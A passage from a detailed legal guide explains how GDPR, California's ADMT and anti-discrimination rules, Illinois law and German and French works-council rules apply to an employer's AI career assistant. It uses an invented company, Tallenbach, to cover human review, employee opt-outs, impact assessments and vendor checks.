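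SB 947 does not protect Kern's Californian colleagues if the top-five shortlist excludes them from a better job. Article 22 of the GDPR may protect them, because Tallenbach's German personnel department runs the tool for everyone. California's separate ADMT rules also cover promotion and pay from 1 January 2027.

Some other parts of SB 947 apply beyond discipline and dismissal. An employer may not use an automated decision system to infer a status that California's anti-discrimination law protects, such as religion, disability or a medical condition. This restores part of what lawmakers removed from AB 1883. If the assistant labelled a Californian engineer "probably ill", the label could break SB 947 even if nobody acted on it. The law also bars employers from using such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them for it. A prediction that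 someone will join a union seems to break this rule only once the employer acts against the person.

### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois regulates a wider range of decisions. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against employees on protected grounds. The rule expressly covers promotion, selection for training, hiring, discipline, dismissal and the terms of employment. Employers also may not use postcodes as a substitute for protected characteristics, and they must tell employees when they use AI in any of these decisions.

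The law covers the effects of an employer's decisions, so an employer can break it without intending to discriminate. Suppose an Illinois company has 100 men and 50 women who could take a leadership course, and its software selects 30 of the men (30%) and nine of the women (18%). The gap does not prove discrimination, since a larger share of the men might have the required experience. But the software might instead favour people who describe their achievements at length, so the company should find the cause before it sends out the invitations.

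The Illinois rule does not require a human to review the selection, and human review is not a defence if the result is discriminatory. Article 22, by contrast, applies to a solely automated rejection even when the ranking is fair.

In 2024, Colorado passed a broader AI law that imposes duties on developers and employers whose systems are a substantial factor in employment decisions. Legislators later postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and proposals to replace it followed. Guides from 2024 and 2025 may therefore describe duties or dates that no longer apply, so employers with staff in Colorado should read the current statute on the legislature's website.

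The next table applies the rules to different uses of a profile. The column on SB 947 refers to its human review rules.

| Use of the profile | Article 22 GDPR | High-risk under the AI Act | SB 947 | Illinois rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting courses that anyone can book | No | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Choosing who gets ten places on a leadership course | Possibly, if nobody reviews the choice and the course leads to promotion | Probably | No | Yes |
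| Top-five shortlist for an internal job | Yes, for applicants nobody reads | Yes | No | Yes |
| Setting pay rises automatically from skill levels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sending engineers to customers according to inferred traits | Only if it significantly affects pay or prospects | Yes | No | Probably |
| Selecting people for dismissal by score | Yes, if nobody genuinely reviews the selection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

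### What makes human review real

Most of these rules depend on whether a person genuinely takes part in the decision. The UK's ICO has published the most practical guidance, but it applies only under British law and was still a draft in 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

Under the draft, as Burges Salmon summarises it, the reviewer must look at the decision while it can still be changed and must have the power to change it. She needs enough training to understand how the system works and where it fails, and she must consider the relevant data. She has to do this for every person, because spot checks leave some decisions unreviewed. The Working Party's EU guidelines similarly require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and do not accept a token gesture.

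The ICO gathered evidence on automated recruitment from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence showed that the tools were making them. Many assumed it was enough for a recruiter to look at the shortlist at some point. Tallenbach's manager makes the same mistake when she reads five names out of 40. The employers volunteered and the study concerned hiring, so it cannot show how common the problem is in career tools.

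The software's own records can reveal whether a review took place:

- The access log shows that nobody opened 35 of the 40 applications.
- The manager opened five applications in 90 seconds.
- The system sent the rejection emails before she opened the list.
- She gave the same reason, "best match", for each of her last 12 appointments.
- Her account does not allow her to change the order or add a name.

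A high rate of agreement between managers and the software is weaker evidence. If managers have followed the ranking in all of 60 vacancies, they may be approving whatever it produces, or the ranking may be good. Tallenbach can test this by hiding the scores for 20 vacancies with 40 applicants each, shuffling the applications and asking managers to read all of them. It then checks how many of the people they chose were in the software's top five.

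If managers chose at random, their preferred person would be on the shortlist in about two or three of the 20 cases, because five is an eighth of 40. If that person is on it in 17 cases, the shortlist would have left them out three times. If the number is eight, it would have left them out 12 times, and managers who used it were depending heavily on the software. Twenty vacancies give only a rough figure. Managers' choices can also be biased, so the trial measures the ranking's influence, not its fairness.

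Tallenbach then changes its procedure so that managers read every application in random order, without scores, and write a short reason for each rejection. The assistant shows its ranking only afterwards, and a manager must look again at any high-scoring applicant she rejected. The software can therefore cause an applicant to be reconsidered but cannot exclude anyone.

With 60 such vacancies a year, reading every application takes 200 hours, while reading only the top five for each vacancy takes 25. The extra 175 hours are a little more than a month of one person's working time, spread across all the managers who hire. Tallenbach can shorten the work by setting a few factual requirements, such as a driving licence, but a person should confirm each rejection on those grounds. Even a simple filter can make an automated decision, since the ICO notes that the rules can apply without complex algorithms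 or AI.

Logs of how long managers spend on each application are also personal data about the managers. Tallenbach should use them to check the review process and keep them out of the managers' appraisals.

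## Letting employees opt out

Tallenbach's managers now read every application, so the assistant no longer rejects anyone by itself. It still profiles all 2,000 employees, and some of them will not want a profile. Employers use "opting out" to mean several arrangements, each of which stops a different part of the processing.

| What the employee does | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
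| Never joins the tool | The chat and anything else that starts only when she signs up | A profile from personnel records, if the employer builds one for everybody |
| Objects under Article 21 of the GDPR | The use she objects to, unless the employer proves compelling grounds | Uses with other legal bases, such as payroll |
| Refuses an automated decision | The software's decision about her, which a person then makes | The profile and its other uses |

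Employees gain little protection by not joining a career-development tool if it imports everyone's records. Article 22 of the GDPR already prohibits most solely automated decisions, so the employees it covers do not have to opt out of them, while employees in California have to opt out themselves.

### Objecting to the profile

Employees can object under Article 21 to processing that rests on legitimate interests or, in the public sector, on a public task. Tallenbach relies on legitimate interests for Kern's job and course suggestions, so she can object to the profile behind them. Article 21 does not cover her bank details, which Tallenbach needs to pay her, or training records that German safety law requires. The chat rests on her consent, which she can withdraw.

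An employee's objection must relate to her "particular situation". Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a public consultation draft on legitimate interests, an employer may ask for more detail but may not dismiss an objection just because it is brief.

Tallenbach then bears the burden of proof. It must stop unless it shows "compelling legitimate grounds" that override Kern's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The assessment it wrote before launch is not enough. According to the EDPB, the grounds should be essential to the employer, such as protecting its systems from serious immediate harm or avoiding a penalty that would seriously affect its business. A use that is merely helpful would not necessarily qualify.

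The law firm Piltz Legal (2024) asked the Board to reconsider, arguing that any interest can be compelling if it outweighs the person's interests once the employer has considered her situation. That reading gives the word "compelling" very little meaning, since an employer's interest must already pass a balancing test before the processing starts. The Board's reading is more convincing, though courts will ultimately decide.

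For a career tool, the disagreement seldom matters. Tallenbach can fill its vacancies without Kern's profile, so it would have to grant her objection to job suggestions. It could probably refuse an objection to its security log, because staff might not be able to trace a break-in from a log with gaps. It could probably also keep a Californian engineer's chemical safety record. The engineer could object because the record rests on legitimate interests, but a severe penalty for missing records is the kind of ground the Board accepts for refusing.

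While Tallenbach checks whether it has grounds to continue, Kern can require it to store the data without otherwise using it. Tallenbach must normally answer her within a month. If her objection succeeds, she can also have the data deleted. She does not need to use a form or cite the right article number, so "please get rid of this profile" is a valid request. Tallenbach must tell staff about the right to object, clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them.

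An employer may go further and grant every objection without asking for a reason. The EDPB treats this as an extra safeguard that can count in the employer's favour when the employer weighs its interests against those of staff. It would also let Kern, who is objecting because of her medical treatment, keep that reason private instead of having to explain it to the personnel department.

### California's right to opt out

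California's rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025), but employers have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Colorado's new ADMT law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect, and is narrower than that law (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

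Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), technology substantially replaces human decisionmaking, and so counts as ADMT, when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
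- has the authority to make or change the decision.

Databases and spreadsheets are normally exempt, but not if they replace a human decision, for example when an employer lets a spreadsheet formula choose whom to promote.

The right to opt out applies to "significant decisions", which in employment are hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension, dismissal, the assignment of work, and pay or "another benefit". If the job was a promotion, the rules covered Tallenbach's old shortlist for the 35 applicants whose details nobody read. They do not cover its new procedure, because a manager analyses each application and makes the decision. The Californian staff therefore have no right under these rules to opt out of it.

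#### Notice before use

An employer must notify people before it uses ADMT for a significant decision. If it collected their data earlier for another purpose, as with most personnel records, it must give the notice before processing the data for the new purpose. Stating the purpose as "to make a significant decision" is too vague, so Tallenbach would have to write something like "to choose which five applicants a manager considers for a team leader job".

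The notice must also explain in plain language which kinds of data affect the result, what the software produces, how the employer uses that output, and how the employer would make the decision for someone who opts out. It must describe the rights to opt out and to obtain information, as well as the ban on retaliation. The employer may leave out trade secrets.

#### How an employee opts out

The employer must offer at least two ways to opt out, and one must match the way it usually deals with the employee. If it deals with staff online, its notice must link to an opt-out form, with a link title such as "Opt-out of Automated Decisionmaking Technology". A cookie banner is not enough. Tallenbach could add an email address or a paper form for engineers who work in customers' laboratories.

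The employee doesn't have to give a reason, create an account or go through a formal identity check. She can also authorise somebody else in writing to opt out for her, which could help someone on sick leave. The employer may offer separate choices for different uses, but must include a single option that covers all of them.

If an employee opts out before the processing starts, the employer must not start it. If she opts out later, the employer must stop as soon as feasible and within 15 business days, tell its vendors to do the same, and give her a way to confirm that it has processed the request. It generally must wait 12 months before asking her to opt back in. It also may not retaliate, for example by refusing her a place on a course.

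### When a Californian employer can refuse

The rules contain several exceptions, and the available ones depend on the decision.

| Decision | Human appeal instead of an opt-out | Another exception |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes | Yes, if the employer uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job |
| Assigning work, setting pay or another benefit | Yes | Yes, if the employer uses the tool solely for that purpose |
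| Promotion | Yes | No |
| Demotion, suspension or dismissal | Yes | No |
| Admission to a vocational programme | Yes | Yes, if the employer uses the tool solely to assess ability to perform in the programme |
| Awarding an educational certificate | Yes | No |

Each exception in the last column applies only if the tool also works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on an exception must identify it in the notice.

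An employer can therefore refuse an opt-out from promotion decisions only if it offers a human appeal. When an employee applies for another job in the same company, it matters whether the move counts as hiring or promotion. If Tallenbach called a move to team leader "hiring", it could try to refuse an opt-out without offering an appeal. The rules do not define either word, but moving a current employee to a more senior job is a promotion in any ordinary sense. A sideways move is harder to classify, so Tallenbach should offer at least an appeal there too.

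The word "solely" also limits the exceptions. Because Tallenbach's assistant matches people to jobs, suggests courses and coaches staff, a regulator that considered the whole product could conclude that the company does not use it solely to assess ability. A flight-risk score would be especially hard to fit within the exceptions, because the rules' definition of "performance at work" excludes an interest in other jobs.

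A human appeal needs a reviewer who understands the output, considers what the employee submits and has the power to overturn the decision. Unlike an opt-out, an appeal is available only after a decision has gone against the employee. Overturning that decision may be awkward if the company has already given the job to somebody else, so Tallenbach would have to keep the vacancy open until the appeal deadline had passed.

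Under the ADMT rules alone, an employer could let software choose whom to dismiss and offer an appeal afterwards. From 1 July 2027, SB 947 will prohibit employers from relying solely on software to dismiss employees, whether or not the employee objects. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that no other US state has such a ban.

#### Course suggestions

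A course suggestion very probably falls outside the ADMT rules. Those rules apply to significant decisions, which have to provide or deny something, and an employee who ignores a suggestion can still book any course she likes.

The answer could change if software chose the ten people who got places on a leadership course. A worker could argue that the course is a vocational programme, or that a free place worth several thousand dollars is "another benefit" alongside pay. The employer could reply that a two-day internal workshop has no admissions process in the usual sense, and that the rules elsewhere describe employment benefits as retirement, health and similar programmes. Nobody can be sure which argument would win. Tallenbach can avoid the question by having a person choose the participants. If the software also marked the final test and decided who received a certificate, the rules would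 apply more clearly, because they list certificates among educational credentials.

### The dispute over California's rules

Earlier drafts were much broader. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* of November 2024 counted technology as ADMT even if it only "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a manager used as a primary factor. The agency's fact sheet on an earlier draft shows that the opt-out would also have covered extensive profiling of workers and the use of personal data to train the technology.

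The part on profiling would have mattered most for career tools, because it would have let employees object to a profile before anyone used it in a decision. But the draft's exceptions for security and for evaluating workers could have let employers keep many of their profiles.

Business groups called the drafts unlawful and burdensome. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the regulator was turning a limited privacy law into broad AI regulation and adding opt-out rights that the legislature had not created. It also called the burdens unreasonable. The practical argument is that an employer would have to maintain a second procedure for everyone who opts out, even where a manager already makes the decision.

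Tallenbach's figures suggest that this argument is only partly right. Its managers spend 175 extra hours a year reading all the applications for 60 vacancies, which is inconvenient but workable. A company with 500 applicants for each job would find this much harder, although it would need the separate procedure only for those who opted out.

The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped the wider definition in 2025 and then drew criticism from both sides. Its *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises public comments and the agency's replies, includes complaints that the new text could still cover decades-old business tools and software for routine bonuses. The agency replied that the duties apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement.

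Other commenters thought the final definition was so narrow that it would exclude many influential systems. They compared it with New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which they said businesses had avoided by adding a minimal human role. They cited research showing that people rely too much on automated recommendations. Some asked the agency to cover tools that only assist a decision, or at least to require that reviewers have enough time and resources.

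The agency replied that analysing the output already includes spending the necessary time on it, and that a business cannot exempt itself by declaring that a person was involved. On that reading, a manager who spends 18 seconds on each of five applications does not count as involved. But employees cannot see how long the manager took, so they may never learn that they had a right to opt out.

The critics have a stronger argument about a manager who reads everything properly but still lets the score decide close cases. California's rules don't cover her decision, although Article 22 of the GDPR could if she draws strongly on the score.

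### An opt-out that works

The assistant needs a separate opt-out for each use of an employee's data, and employees who use one need an alternative to what they give up. Tallenbach adds a single button that turns everything off.

| Use the employee turns off | What she gets instead | What the tool deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Job and course suggestions | A weekly email with every vacancy and course, newest first | Match scores, clicks and searches |
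| Recommending her to managers when she has not applied | The same email, so that she can apply herself | Her entry in managers' search results |
| Skills inferred from her job and courses | A list she writes herself | Inferred skills she has not confirmed |
| Coaching chat | Conversations with a human adviser | Stored chats, memories and skills inferred from chats |

The weekly email must go to everybody. If only employees who opted out received it, anyone who saw it on a colleague's screen would know that the colleague had opted out.

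#### Settings nobody finds

An opt-out has little value if the software starts by itself and the switch is three menus deep. California's rules on how businesses collect choices also apply here, and they prohibit making the path to the more private option longer or harder than the path to the less private one. Offering only "Yes" and "Ask me later" is not an equal choice, and a switch marked only "on" or "off" is confusing without an explanation. Tallenbach could break these rules without meaning to mislead anyone, because compliance depends on a design's effect.

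Some opt-outs are easy to find but expire. In April 2026, Meta announced that a tool would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. After weeks of protest and a petition with more than 1,500 signatures, the company told staff that they could pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). An employee who wanted no logging during an eight-hour day would have to pause it 16 times. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request for a permanent exemption. Meta's tool did not give career advice, but a career assistant that turned its memory back on after each update would also make employees opt out repeatedly.

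#### Lost opportunities

Tallenbach's new hiring procedure puts applicants who opt out at a disadvantage. Managers must take a second look at high scorers they rejected, but an applicant without a profile has no score, so she never gets that second look. The manager can also tell from the missing score that she opted out.

The company can fix both problems by hiding the ranking. For each vacancy, the assistant gives the manager a list of names to reconsider, in random order and without scores. The list contains the high scorers she rejected and every rejected applicant who has no score. If it includes four high scorers and two people without profiles, the manager sees six names and cannot tell why any of them is there.

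#### Profiles that come back

If the personnel system sends job titles and completed courses to the assistant every evening, the software will have built Kern a new profile by the morning after the old one is deleted. Tallenbach therefore needs a list of staff numbers that the import must skip, along with the uses each person has refused.

The opt-out list is sensitive because it names everyone who opted out. Only the import software and two administrators should be able to open it, and managers should see only an ordinary short profile for each person on it. The company can test the system by opting out an invented employee, then searching for her data the next day and again a month later, including in reports and the vendor's copies.

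### How many employees opt out

Employers and vendors can count opt-outs but seldom publish the figures. The nearest large dataset measures how often people use workplace AI. A February 2026 Gallup study of 23,717 US employees found that, where employers provide AI, 46% of non-managers and 67% of leaders use it at least a few times a week.

The other 54% have not necessarily refused anything. Gallup links the differences partly to whether the tools fit the work and whether managers support them. A field engineer may rarely open the assistant because she is often driving, and the software may still profile her.

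A low opt-out rate is also weak evidence of approval, because refusing can be risky. In a survey Fortune (2026) reported in April, 60% of executives said they were considering cutting employees who refuse to adopt AI. The question was about AI tools in general, but employees can hardly be expected to know that a career profile is different. By contrast, many participants in Cullen, Li and Li's experiment refused to share their data when they had no employer to fear.

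Suppose 12 of Tallenbach's 2,000 employees (0.6%) opt out in the first year. The company could time 20 volunteers as they try to turn off job suggestions. If 14 give up, the low opt-out rate mostly reflects how hard the setting is to use. Tallenbach should publish the rate for each country but not for each team, to avoid identifying employees who opt out.

### One request in each country

On Monday 1 March 2027, Kern emails the personnel department to say that she no longer wants the assistant to profile her for jobs, because she told it something personal. The same day, Luis Ortega, an invented engineer at the Californian site, opts out through the link in his notice. He has applied to become a team leader. His site has not yet adopted the new hiring procedure and still uses the top-five shortlist.

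| Step | Kern, Germany | Ortega, California |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Objection under Article 21, and withdrawal of consent for the chat | Opt-out of ADMT for a promotion decision |
| Reason | Her one sentence is enough | None needed |
| Time limit | Answer by 1 April; only storage while Tallenbach checks its grounds | Stop as soon as feasible, by 22 March at the latest |
| Vendor | Delete the data Tallenbach no longer has grounds to keep | Stop using that ADMT on his data within the same time limit |
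| Possible refusal | Only on compelling grounds or for legal claims | Only if Tallenbach had offered a human appeal instead |
| Deletion | Yes, if she wants it | Not part of the opt-out |
| Asking again | No fixed waiting period | Normally not before 1 March 2028 |

Tallenbach removes Kern from the matching system the same day and asks whether she also wants her data deleted. She says yes, so Tallenbach deletes her match scores, her interaction history, her chats with the assistant, and everything the assistant inferred from them. It keeps her job title and work history in the personnel system, the safety training records that the law requires, and the security log until its 180-day retention period ends. Its reply lists what it kept and why, so that she can challenge any item.

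Ortega's request is more urgent than the date in the table suggests. If the shortlist is due to run on 10 March and an administrator can remove him in ten minutes, Tallenbach must not wait until 22 March. A manager then reads his application without a score and decides whether to interview him.

The opt-out ends only the automated decision, so his profile remains. He would need to request deletion separately, and California's rules describe the right to deletion as covering information a business collected from the person, which may leave out skills the software inferred. The state strengthened deletion rights in September 2026 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026), so Tallenbach has to check the new wording before it refuses a request.

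The GDPR probably protects Ortega as well, so he could object to his profile under Article 21. The shortlist probably also breaches Article 22. Tallenbach gives both sites the same opt-out form, accepts every request without asking for a reason, and moves the Californian site to the new hiring procedure.

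## Assessing the tool, consulting staff and checking the vendor

Tallenbach's two sites now share a hiring procedure and an opt-out form, but so far these are only the company's own decisions. The GDPR also requires a written assessment of the assistant's risks. The German works council can delay the launch until it agrees to the tool, and Tallenbach can require from the vendor only what the contract contains. The company should assess the risks, consult the council and check the vendor contract before launch, because this work can change which features it switches on.

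### When an impact assessment is compulsory

An impact assessment is a documented study, done before personal data is processed, of whether the processing is necessary, what risks it poses to people and what safeguards will reduce them. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one when processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. One of the article's examples is the systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, as a basis for decisions that significantly affect them.

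This example covers more than Article 22, which concerns decisions that software makes alone. The Article 29 Working Party noted that Article 35 does not use the word "solely", so the example also includes decisions a manager makes with the help of a profile. Tallenbach therefore needs an assessment even though its managers now read every application.

For less obvious cases, the Working Party's 2017 guidelines on impact assessments list nine criteria, and meeting two is usually enough to require an assessment. A career assistant meets at least four, because it evaluates people, combines data from several sources, uses new technology and profiles employees, whom the guidelines class as vulnerable because they depend on their employer. Even a modest course recommender that estimates skill levels would normally meet two. Germany's data protection authorities also publish a list of processing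 that always requires an assessment, which includes using AI to evaluate personal aspects of people.

An employer that skips a compulsory assessment risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Tallenbach, 2% would be €8 million, so the limit is €10 million.

### What the assessment must contain

Article 35 requires Tallenbach to describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out the measures that will reduce those risks. Tallenbach can attach its data map as most of the description. It must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seek the views of employees or their representatives.

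The assessment has to consider the risks to employees, but a common mistake is to assess the risks to the company instead. A leak of coaching chats could lead to a fine and some bad publicity for Tallenbach, but it could also let Jutta Kern's manager read about her treatment. The harm to her may be severe even if she is the only person affected and the leak is trivial for the company.

If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the employer must consult the data protection authority before using the tool. The authority normally has eight weeks to reply and can extend this by six. The employer must also review its assessment when the risks change, for example when the vendor adds a feature that reads meeting transcripts.

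The AI Act requires its own fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk systems, but in employment this requirement applies only to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so Tallenbach does not need one.

### California's risk assessment

California has required a similar study, called a risk assessment, since 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025), a business must assess a high-risk activity before starting it, regularly submit information about its assessments to the state's privacy regulator, and hand over the reports if the regulator or attorney general demands them.

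Section 7150 of the regulations lists using ADMT for a significant decision among the activities that require an assessment. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* gives the rule of thumb that an employer that has to give notice before using ADMT also has to assess it.

However, an employer may need to carry out an assessment even when it doesn't owe anyone that notice. Section 7150 also requires one when automated processing infers an employee's traits "based upon systematic observation" at work, even if no decision follows. These traits include ability, aptitude, performance at work, health, personal preferences, interests and reliability (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). The regulator dropped the profiling of workers from the right to opt out but kept it among the activities that require an assessment. A Californian engineer may therefore have no right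 under these rules to opt out of profiling that her employer must assess.

The regulations define systematic observation as methodical and regular or continuous observation, and their examples include audio recording and location tracking. Software that scans meeting transcripts every month to infer skills very probably meets this definition, while software that reads a CV once does not. A career chat is harder to classify because the employee decides when to write, but the system records every message and click for as long as she uses it. Tallenbach already has to assess the chat under the GDPR, so it gains nothing by disputing the classification.

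Law firms disagree about whether processing employees' sensitive personal information, which includes health data, triggers a risk assessment. Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations* describes this trigger as applying outside employment and human resources. Squire Patton Boggs says it applies to personnel data too. The regulations exempt only specific routine tasks, such as paying staff, administering benefits and making adjustments the law requires for a disability. Career coaching is not among them, so storing a remark like Kern's about a Californian colleague would require an assessment.

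Employers have until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that started before 1 January 2026 and continues. Tallenbach rented its assistant in 2026, so it has to finish the assessment before it profiles its Californian staff. Some guides mention only the 2027 deadline, which could mislead an employer with a new tool. Information about assessments done in 2026 and 2027 is due by 1 April 2028.

Squire Patton Boggs lists what the study must cover. The employer must state a specific purpose ("improving services" is too generic), estimate how many people the processing affects, describe the logic of any automated decision-making technology, and name the people who approved the decision to go ahead. It must also set out specific benefits and possible harms, such as discrimination, coercion or psychological harm. But the report that California can demand does not have to include the benefits and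 harms, probably because lawmakers feared a constitutional challenge. The regulator may therefore see an employer's decision without learning how it weighed the risks.

| | Article 35 GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| When to do it | Before processing starts | Before processing starts; by 31 December 2027 for activities already running before 2026 |
| Central question | Is the processing necessary and proportionate, and what risks remain? | Do the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits? |
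| Review | When the risks change | At least every three years, and within 45 days of a material change |
| Employees' views | Employer must seek them where appropriate | Employer may seek them |
| Contact with the regulator | Only if a high risk remains, or on request | Regular submission of information; reports on demand |

One document can satisfy both laws if it meets all the requirements of both. Tallenbach writes the assessment to the European standard and adds the items California requires, mainly the benefits, the number of people affected and the names of those who approved it.

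California's Civil Rights Council, which issues the state's anti-discrimination rules for employment, also regulates how long employers must keep records. Since 1 October 2025, they have had to keep records related to automated decision systems for four years, even if the system only assists a human decision. Tallenbach had planned to delete match scores much sooner. For the Californian site, it now archives the ranking and the manager's reasons for each vacancy, and only staff who handle complaints can open the archive. It still deletes daily scores that played no part in a decision.

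The same rules make bias testing more important. Squire Patton Boggs reads them as requiring it. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes them more cautiously, as letting agencies consider whether testing was done when deciding a complaint. On either reading, an employer without test results is in a weaker position.

### Tallenbach's assessment

Tallenbach rates each risk to the employee. Likelihood is high if the company expects the problem to occur every year. Severity is high if the problem could expose something private or damage the employee's job, pay or prospects, and medium if the employee loses an opportunity that will probably come up again. The table shows the five risks that took up most of the discussion.

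| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads health details from a chat | High | High | Filter removes them before storage; managers have no access | Medium |
| A wrong skill costs an applicant a job | High | Medium | Skills stay private until the employee confirms them; managers read every application without scores | Low |
| Managers use coaching data in appraisals or dismissals | Medium | High | No access for managers; ban in the works agreement; regular checks of the access log | Low |
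| Suggestions favour one group of staff | Medium | High | Tests with pairs of invented employees; yearly comparison by sex and age; weekly email of all vacancies | Medium |
| The vendor uses chats for its own purposes | Medium | High | Contract bans it; Tallenbach checks where the software sends data | Low |

The remaining risk from health details is medium because no filter catches everything. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, about 1.4% of messages contained personal information about physical health. If 600 employees each send the career chat 20 messages a year, about 170 of those messages would contain such information at the same rate. A filter that removed 90% of them would leave about 17. People may write about their health more or less often to an employer's career coach than to ChatGPT, so the company will repeat the count after three months.

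The risk of favouring one group also stays at medium, because Tallenbach is fairly small. In a group of 25 part-time engineers, a difference of two or three suggestions could easily be due to chance, so a real bias might go undetected in the yearly comparison for a long time.

The assessment led Tallenbach to change the tool's settings and also to drop a feature the vendor offered, which would have inferred skills from employees' documents and meeting transcripts. The feature would have saved staff from updating their own skill lists, but transcripts contain the words of colleagues and customers, and an employee cannot correct a skill the software took from a meeting without knowing which remark it misread. It would also have worked worst for field engineers such as Kern, so office staff would have had fuller profiles and probably better suggestions.

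This feature was also the part of the tool that most clearly counted as systematic observation in California. Without it, the tool still collects data on clicks and searches, so Tallenbach keeps the Californian assessment.

### What a German works council can block

Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The Federal Labour Court has long held that, despite the word "designed", a device is covered if it is capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. In 2018 the court applied the rule to attendance records in an ordinary Excel spreadsheet. A career assistant that logs searches and infers skills is clearly covered, even if Tallenbach never looks at the logs.

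In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser. The main reason was that the employer could not see what employees typed and so could not use the data to monitor them. Tallenbach can't rely on this decision, because Tallenbach itself rents the assistant and its compliance staff can search the chats.

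If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The employer and works council appoint equal numbers of members, with a neutral chair, and the committee's decision replaces the agreement. If the employer launches the tool anyway, the works council can ask a labour court to stop it. The co-determination right also applies to a trial with real employees, so Tallenbach cannot put off negotiations until after a pilot.

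Other sections of the Act add to this:

- The employer must inform the works council about planned uses of AI in good time (section 90).
- When the works council has to assess AI, the law presumes that it needs an outside expert, and the employer pays (section 80).
- The works council must agree to staff questionnaires and to general principles for assessing employees (section 94). A scale that rates every engineer's skills from one to five could be such a principle.
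- It must also agree to guidelines for selecting people for transfers and dismissals, including guidelines that AI draws up (section 95).

#### Does the right cover data protection itself?

Lawyers disagree about whether the works council can use section 87(1) no. 6 to negotiate data protection rules as such. The state labour court of Hesse held in December 2024 that it cannot. On this view, the employer, as controller, must obey the GDPR whatever the works council wants, so the works council can bargain over how the employer may monitor staff, but not over matters such as encryption or the country where the vendor stores the data.

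The opposing argument starts from the right's purpose, which is to protect employees' personality rights against technical monitoring. How much the employer can learn about Kern depends on which data the tool collects, who can access it and when it is deleted, so a works council that could not discuss these points would have little left to negotiate.

Under either view, the works council can probably negotiate access rights and retention periods, because these determine how closely a manager can monitor someone. The views differ on technical security and the vendor's contract. Even there, the works council has a separate duty under section 80 to check that the employer complies with laws that protect staff, including the GDPR, and it can demand the documents it needs to do so. Tallenbach should check for newer rulings, but the dispute gives it no reason to withhold its impact assessment.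 Sharing the draft is also a way to get the employees' views that Article 35 asks for.

After the ruling in *MK v K GmbH*, an employer and works council cannot agree to anything that falls below the GDPR's standard. The works agreement for the assistant therefore starts from the impact assessment. It lists each kind of data with its purpose, recipients and retention period, and it bans flight-risk scores, mood analysis and predictions about union activity. It also requires new negotiations before the vendor switches on a new feature.

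The Californian site has no works council. Tallenbach can invite some of its staff to comment on the draft, although the Californian rules do not require this.

### The Nanterre order

French employers have a weaker duty than German ones, but the courts enforce it before a tool is fully in use. A company with at least 50 employees must consult its staff committee, the *comité social et économique*, before it introduces new technology. The committee gives an opinion but cannot veto the project. It normally has one month to respond, or two if it appoints an expert.

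On 14 February 2025, the court in Nanterre, near Paris, ruled in urgent proceedings against an employer that had started using several AI tools while this consultation was still open. The employer argued that it was only running a pilot. The court found that the employees involved were already using the tools, at least in part, and treated the pilot as the first stage of the launch. It ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation was complete, with a financial penalty for non-compliance.

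The order came from a court of first instance in summary proceedings, so another French court could distinguish a pilot from a launch differently. A demonstration with invented data would probably not count as a launch, because no employee depends on the tool or appears in it. Tallenbach has no French staff, but a company that rolls out one career assistant across Europe could have to stop using it everywhere if it cannot switch the software off in a single country.

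### The AI Act's duty to inform workers

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk AI system at work. It gives them no right to be consulted or to approve the system, but the Act leaves stronger national rules in place. The duty starts in December 2027 with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems and, like them, may not apply to Tallenbach's older system.

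The duty adds little in Germany, where the works council has to agree first. It matters more in companies without staff representatives, because it also requires the employer to inform workers directly. Tallenbach informs all 2,000 employees at launch, since the GDPR and California's rules require most of the same information anyway.

### Checking the vendor

Tallenbach's assessment assumes that the vendor uses the data only to run the assistant. The sales material cannot prove this, so the company reads the contract, including any linked documents, and tests what it can.

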